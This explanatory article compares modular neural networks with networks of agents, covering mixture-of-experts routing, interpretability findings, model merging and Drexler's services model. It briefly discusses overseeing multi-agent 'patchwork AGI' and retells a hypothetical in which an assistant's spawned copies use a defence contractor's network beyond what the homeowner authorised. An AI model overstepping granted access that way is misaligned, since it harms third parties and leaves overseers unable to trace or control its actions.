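# The boundary between a modular neural network and a network of separate agents

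## What a modular network and a network of agents are

A modular neural network is a single AI model with parts that switch on and off depending on the input. A network of agents is a group of AI programs that divide a job among themselves, each with its own task and its own record of the work so far. Someone who types a question into a commercial AI product usually cannot tell which kind of system produced the answer. Engineers also build systems in between, such as products that send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or teams of agents that are all copies of one model.

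Whether the two differ in kind or only in degree matters in practice. Most methods for testing and controlling AI apply to one model at a time, so a safety team needs to know when a result about a model also holds for a group that contains it. A court that wants to assign blame for a harm has to reason in the other direction, from what the group did back to a part.

### Basic terms

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed while it runs. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. An activation is a vector that the network computes internally while it processes an input, so activations vary with the input.

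A forward pass is one run of the computation from input to output. A language model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a 300-token reply takes roughly 300 forward passes through the same parameters.

Training sets the parameters. The network processes a passage of text, and a loss function scores how badly it predicted each next token. The usual score is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next: about 0.69 if p was one half, about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it:

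θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Each step adjusts every parameter that contributed to the prediction, so the parts of a network adapt to one another as well as to the data.

A base model is one trained set of parameters, and many copies of it can run at once. An instance is one running copy with its own input and history, so two people using the same chatbot at the same moment are using two instances of one base model. An agent is an instance or program that works on a task over several steps, with its own context (the text and data available to it) and usually with tools such as web search.

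### One model answering a question

Suppose a user asks which sport made Michael Jordan famous, and the reply so far reads "Michael Jordan plays". *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses those three words to show how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, produces the next word. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a second layer that works on each position separately.

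In their example, an attention head (one of several units in an attention layer) carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". At that position, other layers combine the two names into a representation of the person and retrieve what the parameters store about him, including that he plays basketball. Another attention head moves that result to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball" as the likely next token.

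Even a modest model passes a lot of information between its parts. Beckmann and Butlin use the example of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that they estimate is at most a twentieth the size of the leading systems. By their count, when it predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 attention links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, so together they carry about eight million numbers for one token. Users cannot query a single attention head, and no one has specified a task for any individual head.

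This is a monolithic system, meaning its capability lies in one model. A mixture-of-experts model still fits this description. Its router selects some of many interchangeable sub-networks for each token, but all of them read from and write to the same stream of activations.

### Four agents writing a financial report

For example, a user might ask a team of four agents for a financial analysis of a company. Agent A receives the request but cannot do the analysis alone, so it asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from those documents. Agent D runs code on the figures to work out the trends and returns the result to agent A, which writes the summary that the user sees as a single report.

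The team can produce a financial analysis that no member can produce alone, so it is a collective system, meaning one whose capability comes from several models or agents working together. The members exchange ordinary material, with documents going from B to C and a table of numbers from C to D. Similar teams, often much larger, are already commercial products. The developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents that the model directs itself.

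In December 2025, safety researchers used the four-agent team to illustrate what they named the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and safety research has mostly assumed that it would arrive as one model. The patchwork hypothesis is that general capability may first appear in a group of agents whose skills and tools complement one another, even though no single agent has it. This could happen without any laboratory announcing or even noticing it, since testing each of the four agents separately would show only narrow abilities.

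The proponents argue that if the capability lies in the exchanges between agents, overseers can regulate those exchanges with verified identities for agents, records of every transaction and automatic cut-offs when activity spikes. They see this as potentially easier than aligning the opaque internals of a single model.

Two remarks in the paper make it hard to say where a patchwork stops and a single network begins. The first is that the agents may all be copies of one base model, differing only in their instructions, context and tools. The team then has one set of parameters, as a modular network does. The second is that stable sub-networks with high-bandwidth links are expected to form among the agents in some cases, so a loose market of programs could develop a tightly coupled core. The paper recommends that monitors search the pattern of interactions for such a core.

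They set aside modular systems that a developer assembles on purpose, because the developer can add safeguards while building them, whereas nobody is in a position to do that for a patchwork that grows by itself. This is a sensible way to choose what to worry about, but it sorts systems by whether someone is in charge of them, so two teams with identical wiring could be classified differently.

### The precedent: Drexler's services model

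The idea that general ability could belong to a collection of systems predates current agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a bounded task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a text. Complex services combine narrower ones, some of which only coordinate the others. Developing a new service is itself a service, so the collection can in principle extend to any task. In this model, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection, and a single all-purpose agent is one optional product among many.

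Drexler also argued against treating such a collection as one agent. He started from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anything whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, a score over outcomes. Individual services can easily meet that condition; a program that acts only once, for example, cannot be inconsistent. But the group need not act as if it maximised a utility function, even if each service does, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and rational agents who interact can reach an outcome that all of them like less than another possible one. A client may even want services to work against each other, with one proposing a plan and another criticising it.

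His more basic objection is that someone who deals with several agents can choose to consult one or its competitor, and a model that treats them as one entity removes that choice. This seems right, but whether a person has that choice depends on their role. The user of the financial-report team deals only with agent A, while the company that runs the team can question any of the four agents.

Drexler accepted that people could combine services into a unitary agent, and he counted the unplanned emergence of one as "a real concern", which is roughly the starting point of the patchwork hypothesis. As evidence that broad systems coordinate narrower ones, he cited examples ranging from business corporations to a mixture-of-experts translation network, in which small sub-networks specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. His report therefore contains both an early form of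 the view that modules and agents lie on one continuum and an argument that a group of agents differs in structure from a single agent.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but doubts many of the conclusions. A criticism in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from more than four years after the report, is more relevant to the boundary. The essay says that Drexler left out base models (which it calls "foundation models") and that his picture suggested training a separate model from scratch for each task, which is wasteful. In its invented example, automating ten tasks from scratch at $1 trillion each costs $10 trillion, while building a general model for $999 billion and adapting it to each task for $1 billion costs $1.009 trillion.

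Economics of that kind favour a few base models with many descendants, and a fault in an ancestor may turn up in all of them. The essay still credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of a single huge, unified one. Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that its abstract model had fitted events quite well, though language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Both views can be right, because an economy can contain many services that run on very few sets of parameters.

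### What "one system" can mean

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant, a future version of Claude, speed up the home internet connection. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service that runs on another company's model. Meanwhile, a cluster of small open-source agents probes the router, and a home-automation assistant coordinates. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised a routing. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask, "How many AI actors are there in this story?"

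The story has no single answer because the question runs together at least four others.

One is whether the parts share one set of parameters. The eighteen Claudes do, but the other company's model has different parameters. This is the easiest of the four to settle for someone with access to the files, but it may settle little else. Beckmann and Butlin report the philosopher David Chalmers's argument against identifying an AI individual with its model. He argues that a model is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and produces wildly different behaviour in different contexts.

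Another question is whether there is one running process. Hardware is a poor guide to this, because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count by "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation wherever the computing happens, which is also the sense of "instance" defined above. Some products switch models in the middle of a conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin count as two individuals and Chalmers counts as one continuous thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights persist from one forward pass to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention links carry far more forward than the transcript does.

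Another criterion is whether the system has one goal. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thick" identity for sorting AIs into stable units with coherent goals. They are interested in deterrence, and a penalty changes behaviour only if it falls on the entity whose goals it frustrates. The members of a swarm of copies may share one goal or have competing ones, and an investigator can't tell which from the parameters or the number of processes.

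The last is whether the parts have one operator, the organisation that runs a part and can inspect, change or stop it. Arbel and colleagues' "thin" identity is similar, but it ties each action to a responsible human, who may be an operator or the homeowner who tapped "Yes".

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) relays a longer list, with six ways to frame an AI "self": weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the system together with its scaffolding or situation. The four questions are enough to show how the answers can differ for the financial-report team. If one company runs all four agents on one base model, with a single assignment, the team has one set of parameters, four instances, one operator and, arguably, one goal. If a search firm instead supplies agent B and a cloud provider supplies agent D, each with its own model and commercial aims, there are three operators and three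 sets of parameters, and the number of goals is unclear. Every message between the agents could still be the same, word for word.

Four differences between a modular network and a network of agents may have consequences of their own, and each is open to evidence:

- Joint training means adjusting the parameters of several parts against one shared objective. The parts of an ordinary network go through it together, while agents may come from separate training runs.
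- Parts may have separate goals, so that one can gain at another's expense, or they may all be scored by the same quantity.
- Separate operators may run the parts, in which case no single organisation can inspect or stop the whole.
- The interface, the channel through which one part passes information to another, may carry text that people can read or activations that they cannot.

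## Mixture-of-experts models: parts chosen inside one network

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call mixture-of-experts the dominant design for scaling up language models. The router leaves most of the sub-networks unused for any given token, so a model can store far more parameters than it uses at once. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, cite earlier work in which such models used only 2–15% of their parameters for a given input.

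The word "expert" suggests a specialist that can be consulted separately, like an agent in the financial-report team. Whether the sub-networks fit that description depends on how the model uses them and what they have learned.

### How a token passes through the experts

Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it, so block l of a transformer updates the stream r like this:

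r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δr(attention) + Δr(feed-forward)

In an ordinary ("dense") model, the second term comes from one feed-forward network. This network multiplies the vector by a matrix of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with N smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, and adds a router. The layer then works in five steps:

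1. The router multiplies the incoming vector x by a small matrix of its own, which gives one score per expert.
2. The layer keeps the k highest scores and skips all the other experts (top-k selection).
3. A softmax function turns the surviving scores s into positive weights that sum to one: g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j).
4. Each selected expert processes the same x and returns a vector E_i(x). The layer's output is the weighted sum y = Σ g_i E_i(x), where g_i is zero for every skipped expert.
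5. The layer adds y to the stream, and the next layer reads the result.

Take a toy stream with two numbers per token (a real one has hundreds or thousands) and a layer with four experts and k = 2. Suppose a token arrives as x = (1, 2) and the router's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Experts 3 and 4 do no work. For the other two, g₁ = e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and g₂ = 0.27. If expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 2 returns (−1, 2), then

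y = 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (−1, 2) = (0.46, 0.54)

and the stream becomes (1.46, 2.54). Some models apply the softmax to all four scores before they drop any, which would give weights of 0.64 and 0.24 here. Either way, the next layer receives only the total. It cannot recover which expert contributed what, since one expert that returned (0.46, 0.54) with a weight of 1 would have left the same numbers in the stream.

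The next block repeats the procedure with its own router and experts, and the model goes through all the blocks again for the next token. The table gives the settings of five open models, taken from Herbst and colleagues and from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *The Illusion of Specialization*. The last column is calculated by multiplication.

| Model (developer) | Layers with experts | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Expert runs per token |
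|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B (Mistral) | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (DeepSeek) | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 208 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 384 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses eight experts 48 times for every token, so a 300-token reply takes about 115,000 expert runs and no single expert produces it.

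### Keeping all the experts in use

With top-k selection, gradient descent updates only the experts that took part in a prediction, so an expert with a small early advantage gets more training, improves and receives still more tokens. Lasy and colleagues explain that, without intervention, models tend to collapse onto a few experts and leave the others undertrained.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use of the experts that developers add to the prediction loss. A simple version is N Σ f_i p_i, where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of a batch's tokens sent to expert i, and p_i is the average probability the router gave that expert. With four experts used equally, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4.

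The penalty affects what experts learn, because the router has to fill quotas that have nothing to do with what a token means. Lasy and colleagues point out that if a batch covers only a few subjects, the router can fill its quotas only by scattering tokens from the same subject over many experts. They offer this as one reason to expect individual experts to handle a mix of subjects. The effect would matter most with small batches, and they note that OLMoE trained on batches of four million tokens.

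Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, alongside the six that the router selects for each token. The shared experts are meant to collect general knowledge so that the routed ones can specialise.

### Competition within a single loss

Mixture-of-experts models go back to Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. When a single network learns several subtasks, a correction that helps one can damage another. To reduce this interference, Jacobs and colleagues trained several small expert networks together with a gating network (now called a router), so that a correction for one kind of case would mostly change the experts that handle it.

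Earlier systems of this sort had blended the experts' outputs and scored the blend. If d is the desired output, o_i the output of expert i and p_i its share in the blend, the error was

E = ‖d − Σ p_i o_i‖²

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts have equal shares. Expert A outputs 8 and expert B outputs 14. The blend is 11, which is too high, so gradient descent lowers both outputs. A was already too low, and the correction moves it further from the right answer, since under this loss its job is to cancel B's mistake. Jacobs and colleagues observed that such coupling makes experts cooperate, but with many of them at work on every case. They proposed scoring each expert against the whole answer instead:

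E = Σ p_i ‖d − o_i‖²

Now gradient descent raises A's output towards 10 whatever B does. For their simulations they preferred a third version, which performed better:

E = −log Σ p_i exp(−½‖d − o_i‖²)

This one weights each expert's correction by how well it fits the case relative to the others. In the example, A gets 99.8% of the weight and B gets 0.2%, so the expert that was already closest adapts fastest. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) describe how gradient descent then raises the share of any expert that does better than average on a case and improves each expert on the cases where its share is high. By the end of training, the gating network gives almost all of each case to one expert.

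Jacobs and colleagues called this competition. The word is misleading if it suggests rivals, because there is only one loss for the whole system, and gradient descent lowers it by adjusting the experts and the gating network together. An expert that "loses" a case has no score of its own that goes down. Its parameters simply change less on that case. (Whether parts of a network can have goals in some stronger sense is a separate matter.)

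They tested the method on recordings of 75 speakers, training it to tell four vowels apart. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the same accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size (90% on new speakers) in about half as many passes through the data. All but two or three experts ended up with shares of practically zero. Without instructions on how to divide the vowels, one expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, while others learned to separate the second pair.

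Nowlan and Hinton found that the experts' specialties depended on the gating network's input. When the gating network received only the sound frequencies, the experts specialized in vowels by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity and only the experts received the frequencies, the experts specialized by speaker. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children.

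Current language models differ from the 1991 method on the point its inventors cared about most. A modern layer adds its selected experts' outputs together, and the loss depends only on the model's final prediction. This is the earlier blended arrangement, with top-k selection to limit how many experts take part. An expert in Qwen3 therefore learns to supply whatever the other selected experts and the other layers do not provide, whereas each expert in 1991 learned to produce a complete answer. In this respect, the 1991 experts were closer to independent problem-solvers than current ones are.

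### What the experts specialise in

The number of experts in a model probably affects how close it comes to the obvious division of work, with one expert for mathematics and another for law. *MoE Lens* (2026) cites earlier work that found a lot of redundancy in models with few experts, while a model with far more developed experts for topics as narrow as chemical compounds.

#### The same experts across subjects

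Wang and colleagues tested the guess on OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's weights at the last token. For each domain, they averaged these weights and listed the k experts with the highest averages. They compared each pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

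If each domain had its own experts, the similarity would be near 0. The average was 0.8735 for OLMoE and 0.8670 for both DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3. A similarity of 0.87 means that two lists of eight experts share about seven and a half, while two random lists of eight from a pool of 64 would share one on average. The lowest values were 0.80 for OLMoE, 0.71 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.53 for Qwen3. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3 have the same average to four decimal places despite their different minima, which may be a copying error, but the paper's layer-by-layer plot also shows high overlap in all three models.

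Wang and colleagues call the recurring experts a "Standing Committee". In the layers they highlight, the committee has two to five experts, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite it receives 70.5% of the routing weight. Routed experts in that model became generalists even though it already has shared experts for general work.

They also argue that larger pools make the concentration worse, because the Gini coefficient rises from 0.90 for OLMoE with 64 experts to 0.95 for Qwen3 with 128. This coefficient measures inequality and is 0 for equal shares and close to 1 when a few experts get all the weight. The larger pool alone can explain this rise. If the same eight experts always split the weight equally, the coefficient is 1 − 8/64 = 0.875 with 64 experts and 1 − 8/128 = 0.9375 with 128.

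Reading the router at the last token is a bigger weakness. Exam prompts often end the same way, and a router may well select the same experts for the same closing words whether the question was about law or algebra. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages and still found small committees, though their share of the weight ranged from 12% to 66% across layers. Membership is also sensitive to k. When they changed OLMoE's k from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members were still in the committee.

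They tested whether the committee matters by silencing it in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the three layers they highlight, this cut accuracy on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. They acknowledge that they did not silence a random group of experts for comparison, so losing any group of that size might do similar damage.

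Routing by language looks less uniform. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared each expert's average routing weight on Hebrew and English text and counted the expert as language-specific if the relative difference exceeded 0.1. By that standard, 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen base model were language-specific, compared with about a quarter in an Nvidia Nemotron model. The threshold is low, though, so an expert counted as Hebrew-specific may still process plenty of English.

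#### Narrow operations

Herbst and colleagues first studied individual neurons, the single entries in the vector that an expert computes internally. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as "verb", "loop in a program" or "superscript in LaTeX" (a typesetting language for mathematics). For each concept, they trained a simple classifier that could read only a few neurons. Classifiers that read a single neuron did much better on experts than on dense networks, and the gap was widest for models that select the smallest fraction of their experts. A neuron inside an expert is therefore more likely to represent a single concept than a neuron in a dense network.

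Part of the gap may come from the search procedure, which kept the best result for each concept from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but from only 32 layers in the dense model of the same family.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts in selected layers of three models. A language model read 20 passages in which an expert had changed the stream most and wrote a one-sentence description, and another model used it to pick out further passages. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and another works mostly on patents and legal citations. A Qwen3 expert completes the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The researchers conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks, and that both broad subjects and single tokens are the wrong level of description.

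Their test of cause and effect is weaker than it looks. They wrote sentences to trigger particular OLMoE experts and found that the intended expert was usually the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. Only eight experts run per token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On control sentences the expert was idle in 80% of cases, but an expert picked at random would be idle in 87.5% (56 of 64). The intended expert was consistently active on the sentences written to trigger it, which does support the labels because it would be unlikely by chance.

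#### Several unrelated specialities

Lasy and colleagues accept that experts specialise but doubt that one description can fit an expert. They suggest that each expert covers a collection of unrelated narrow topics, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few "features", each of which usually matches a recognisable concept. For every expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and one of OLMoE, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router selects that expert and assigned each feature to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. A pure specialist's features would all fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b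 and 10.8 in OLMoE, closer to random than to pure. One expert, for example, responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

Lasy and colleagues also rescored the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues under stricter conditions, and its average fell to 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Much of the drop comes from the change in test. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so a scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.67. In the new test only 15% of passages were positive, which lowers that scorer's result to 0.26. But the method of Lasy and colleagues, which describes an expert through many features, reached 0.49 and 0.60 on the new test, so the single-sentence labels do seem to miss a good deal.

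Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what an expert contributes after the router has selected it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each feature's activation. In layer 30, the most heavily weighted expert got 23% of the routing weight on average, but the largest contributor to a given feature supplied 51% of that feature's activation. Between 57% and 62% of features, depending on the layer, had exactly one dominant expert, defined as one whose share averaged at least 20% over the text.

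They asked another model to judge how many of the features dominated by an expert fitted a theme. For expert 50 in layer 30, 86.7% of these features were about Java programming, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from the other experts. Expert 57 similarly specialized in front-end web code, and expert 1 in geometry. Expert 72, however, combined algorithms with exercise and health, the kind of mixture Lasy and colleagues predict. Of the layer's 128 experts, 36 dealt mainly with text form, language, or names and identifiers, which a list of school subjects would not have covered.

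### How far these findings agree

The four accounts measure different things, so they may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues look at which experts the router favours on average for a subject, and Lasy and colleagues at what predicts a selection. Herbst and colleagues look at the passages where an expert has the most influence, and Zhuo and colleagues at which expert drives each feature. For example, an expert could be selected in all nine exam domains and still do something narrow in each.

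Two of the studies cover the same layer of Qwen3, which allows a rough check. Wang and colleagues number layers from 1, while Zhuo and colleagues do not say whether they start at 0 or 1. If both start at 1, the committee in layer 30 is experts 40, 65 and 116, and Zhuo and colleagues list expert 40 under competitive programming. If Zhuo and colleagues start at 0, the matching committee is experts 24, 57 and 92, and expert 57 is their front-end web specialist. Either way, assuming the papers number experts alike, one of the supposed generalists is a programming specialist. Web-code features can hardly matter for a question about ethics or anatomy, so an expert that drives them must either do something else there or contribute less than its routing weight suggests.

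Zhuo and colleagues also report a Jaccard similarity close to zero between the sets of features that two experts dominate. This is consistent with the 0.87 from Wang and colleagues, which compares the sets of experts that two subjects use. Subjects can share the same group of experts while those experts divide the features among themselves.

The findings still differ on how coherent a single expert is. One Java expert has 86.7% of its features on a single theme, while another expert covers both preprocessors and spices. Differences between the models may explain some of this, as may the choice of features, since the features an expert drives need not be the ones that lead the router to select it. None of the studies found a model whose experts correspond to whole subjects. There is good evidence that experts have narrow functions, though many have several. This evidence comes from open models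 of at most 30 billion parameters.

### What an expert lacks that an agent has

Unlike an agent, an expert in a language model has no context of its own, cannot keep a memory, takes no actions and does not work over several steps.

An expert has no context of its own because it receives only one vector for one token, the same vector that every other selected expert receives. The attention layers have already mixed information from earlier text into that vector, so the expert's output can depend on that text, but the expert cannot look up earlier words. In the financial-report team, by contrast, agent C has documents that agent D never sees.

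An expert also keeps no memory from one token to the next. Its parameters store a great deal from training, but the same input x always gives the same output E_i(x), whatever happened at the previous token. The text and the attention layers' record of it do persist through a conversation, but they belong to the whole network.

Actions also come from the whole network rather than from any one expert. The layer scales an expert's output and adds it to the stream. Software draws a token only after the last layer, and a product may turn that token into a web search. An expert also does not work in steps of its own. It runs once for each token the router sends it, and it cannot request another turn or pass a question to a second expert, as agent A does with agent B.

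All four are missing because each expert is designed as a feed-forward network inside one forward pass, and more training would not add them. Training the experts separately would give them different histories, but it would not add any of the four either.

Some of them would be fairly easy to change in the design. The weighted sum requires only that each E_i accept a vector and return one. An expert with an attention layer could read earlier text selectively, and one that stored a vector from token to token would have a memory. The parts of a mixture can also receive different inputs. Nowlan and Hinton gave their gating network information about the speaker that the experts did not get.

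Actions and independent steps are harder to add, because a layer needs all its experts' outputs before the next layer can start. If one expert stopped to run a web search, the whole network would have to wait for it while computing a single token. To let experts work independently, a designer would have to move the routing out of the layer and choose a part for a whole question or task, and a part that can handle a whole question is itself a model.

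## Merged models and experts trained apart

Developers can also combine several complete models into one. Merging blends the models' parameters into a single set the size of one original. Alternatively, developers can keep each model's parameters intact and add a router that chooses among them. Either way, different people may have trained the models on different data at different times, but developers can remove a model later only if its parameters were kept separate.

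### Blending parameters

The simplest merge averages two models number by number:

θ_merged = ½θ_A + ½θ_B

Two models can be merged only if they have the same architecture, so that every parameter of one has a counterpart in the other. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either parent. An ensemble runs both models and averages the probabilities they output, which doubles the compute. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work on "model soups", in which averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained further on a narrower set of examples, improved accuracy and robustness.

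A year later, a group that included several of the same researchers introduced the task vector, the difference between a model's parameters after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Suppose a base model has three parameters, (0.5, −0.2, 1.0). Fine-tuning on mathematics changes them to (0.6, −0.2, 1.0), and fine-tuning on law changes them to (0.5, −0.2, 0.8). The task vectors are (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.2). Adding both to the base gives (0.6, −0.2, 0.8), which contains each change at full strength. The plain average of the two tuned models is (0.55, −0.2, 0.9), which contains half of each.

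Real task vectors overlap, and two of them may change the same parameter in opposite directions. The TIES method drops the smallest changes and then, for each parameter, averages only the changes in the dominant direction. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

These methods leave the developer with many settings to choose. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to set, for each layer, how many changes to drop and how heavily to weight each model. The algorithm draws a batch of candidate settings at random, builds a merged model from each, scores it on a chosen task, such as mathematics problems in several languages, and draws the next batch closer to the settings that scored best. The search never trains the parents' parameters, but it does score the merged model as a whole against one objective.

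### Why merged models usually share an ancestor

Averaging can fail completely even when both parents are perfect. The function relu(z), common in neural networks, returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). A small network can therefore compute |x| with two hidden units (units between the input and the output):

output = relu(a₁x) + relu(a₂x)

Network A has a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 1. For x = 3, A computes 3 + 0 and B computes 0 + 3, and both are also correct for every other input. Averaging their weights gives a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every x. An ensemble of A and B would still return 3 for x = 3.

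The order of the hidden units doesn't affect what a network computes. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same one. Permutation alignment fixes this by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Swapping B's units gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, which is the same as A, so the average is also A.

Researchers describe the difference by looking at the straight line between two sets of parameters:

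θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t from 0 to 1

A mode is a low-loss solution found by training. Two modes are linearly connected if the loss does not rise along the straight line between their parameters, and any rise is called a barrier. At a fraction t of the way from A to B, a₁ = 1 − 2t and a₂ = −(1 − 2t), so the output is |1 − 2t| · |x|. The output is half the correct value a quarter of the way along and 0 at the midpoint, then rises back to |x| at B. Swapping B's units makes its parameters identical to A's, which removes the barrier.

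According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), Frankle and colleagues demonstrated linear mode connectivity in 2020 for networks that started from the same initial parameters, and Entezari and colleagues then conjectured that networks with different starting points are also connected once their units are reordered to match. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) wrote three algorithms that look for a matching order, and they joined independently trained image classifiers with no loss barrier. The networks had to be far wider than usual (16 or 32 times, according to *Mode Combinability*). *Git Re-Basin* also describes a counterexample to the theory that all good solutions are equivalent after reordering.

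Developers of language models mostly avoid the problem by merging models that descend from the same trained model, because the units of such models are already in the same order. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) show how much this matters in *Branch-Train-Merge*. They trained eight language models on different kinds of text, such as court opinions and web pages, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

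When the eight models shared only their random starting parameters, averaging them gave perplexities in the thousands on these texts, compared with about 20 for an ordinary small model. The averages became usable when a large part of the training budget went to a single "seed" model, from which the eight were then trained separately. For the smallest models, seed training had to take up about 60% of the budget for the average to work on unfamiliar kinds of text.

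Copies of one trained model can still drift too far apart to be merged by averaging their weights. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) adapted copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The original model scored 31.3 on average across seven categories of benchmarks. When the mathematics and code copies had first gone through long further pretraining on specialised text, the merged model scored 6.5. Without that stage it scored 36.9, compared with 47.8 for a single model that learned all four subjects together.

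### Specialists that stay separate

In Branch-Train-Merge, the method that Li and colleagues propose, the "merge" step does not have to blend any parameters. It adds a finished specialist to a collection. Each specialist is a complete language model, and the usual way to use the collection is as a weighted ensemble:

p(next token) = Σ_j p(next token | specialist j) · p(j | text so far)

The second factor measures how well specialist j has predicted the text so far. Suppose a legal model and a programming model start with equal shares, and the legal model assigned the text so far eight times the probability that the programming model did. Their shares become 8/9 and 1/9. If the legal model gives the next word a probability of 0.3 and the programming model gives it 0.03, the ensemble gives it 0.27.

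With 1.3 billion parameters per specialist, the ensemble reached a perplexity of 14.6 over 16 kinds of text. A single model of that size with the same training budget reached 16.3. An ensemble trained on random slices of the data scored 18.9, so the gain came from specialisation and not simply from having eight models.

Li and colleagues also tried leaving a specialist out. This raised the ensemble's perplexity on the kind of text that specialist had learned by 9 to 14 points, from starting values between 17 and 19. Removing a specialist guarantees that its data no longer influences the ensemble only if the seed model never saw that data. Even then, another specialist may have learned from similar text.

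*Branch-Train-MiX*, a 2024 successor, combines such specialists into one mixture-of-experts model. The specialists first train in complete separation. Their feed-forward networks become the experts, while the method averages their attention layers into one shared set. The whole merged model then trains on the combined data, so the other contributors' text also changes each expert's parameters. Deleting an expert afterwards would therefore no longer remove its contributor's influence.

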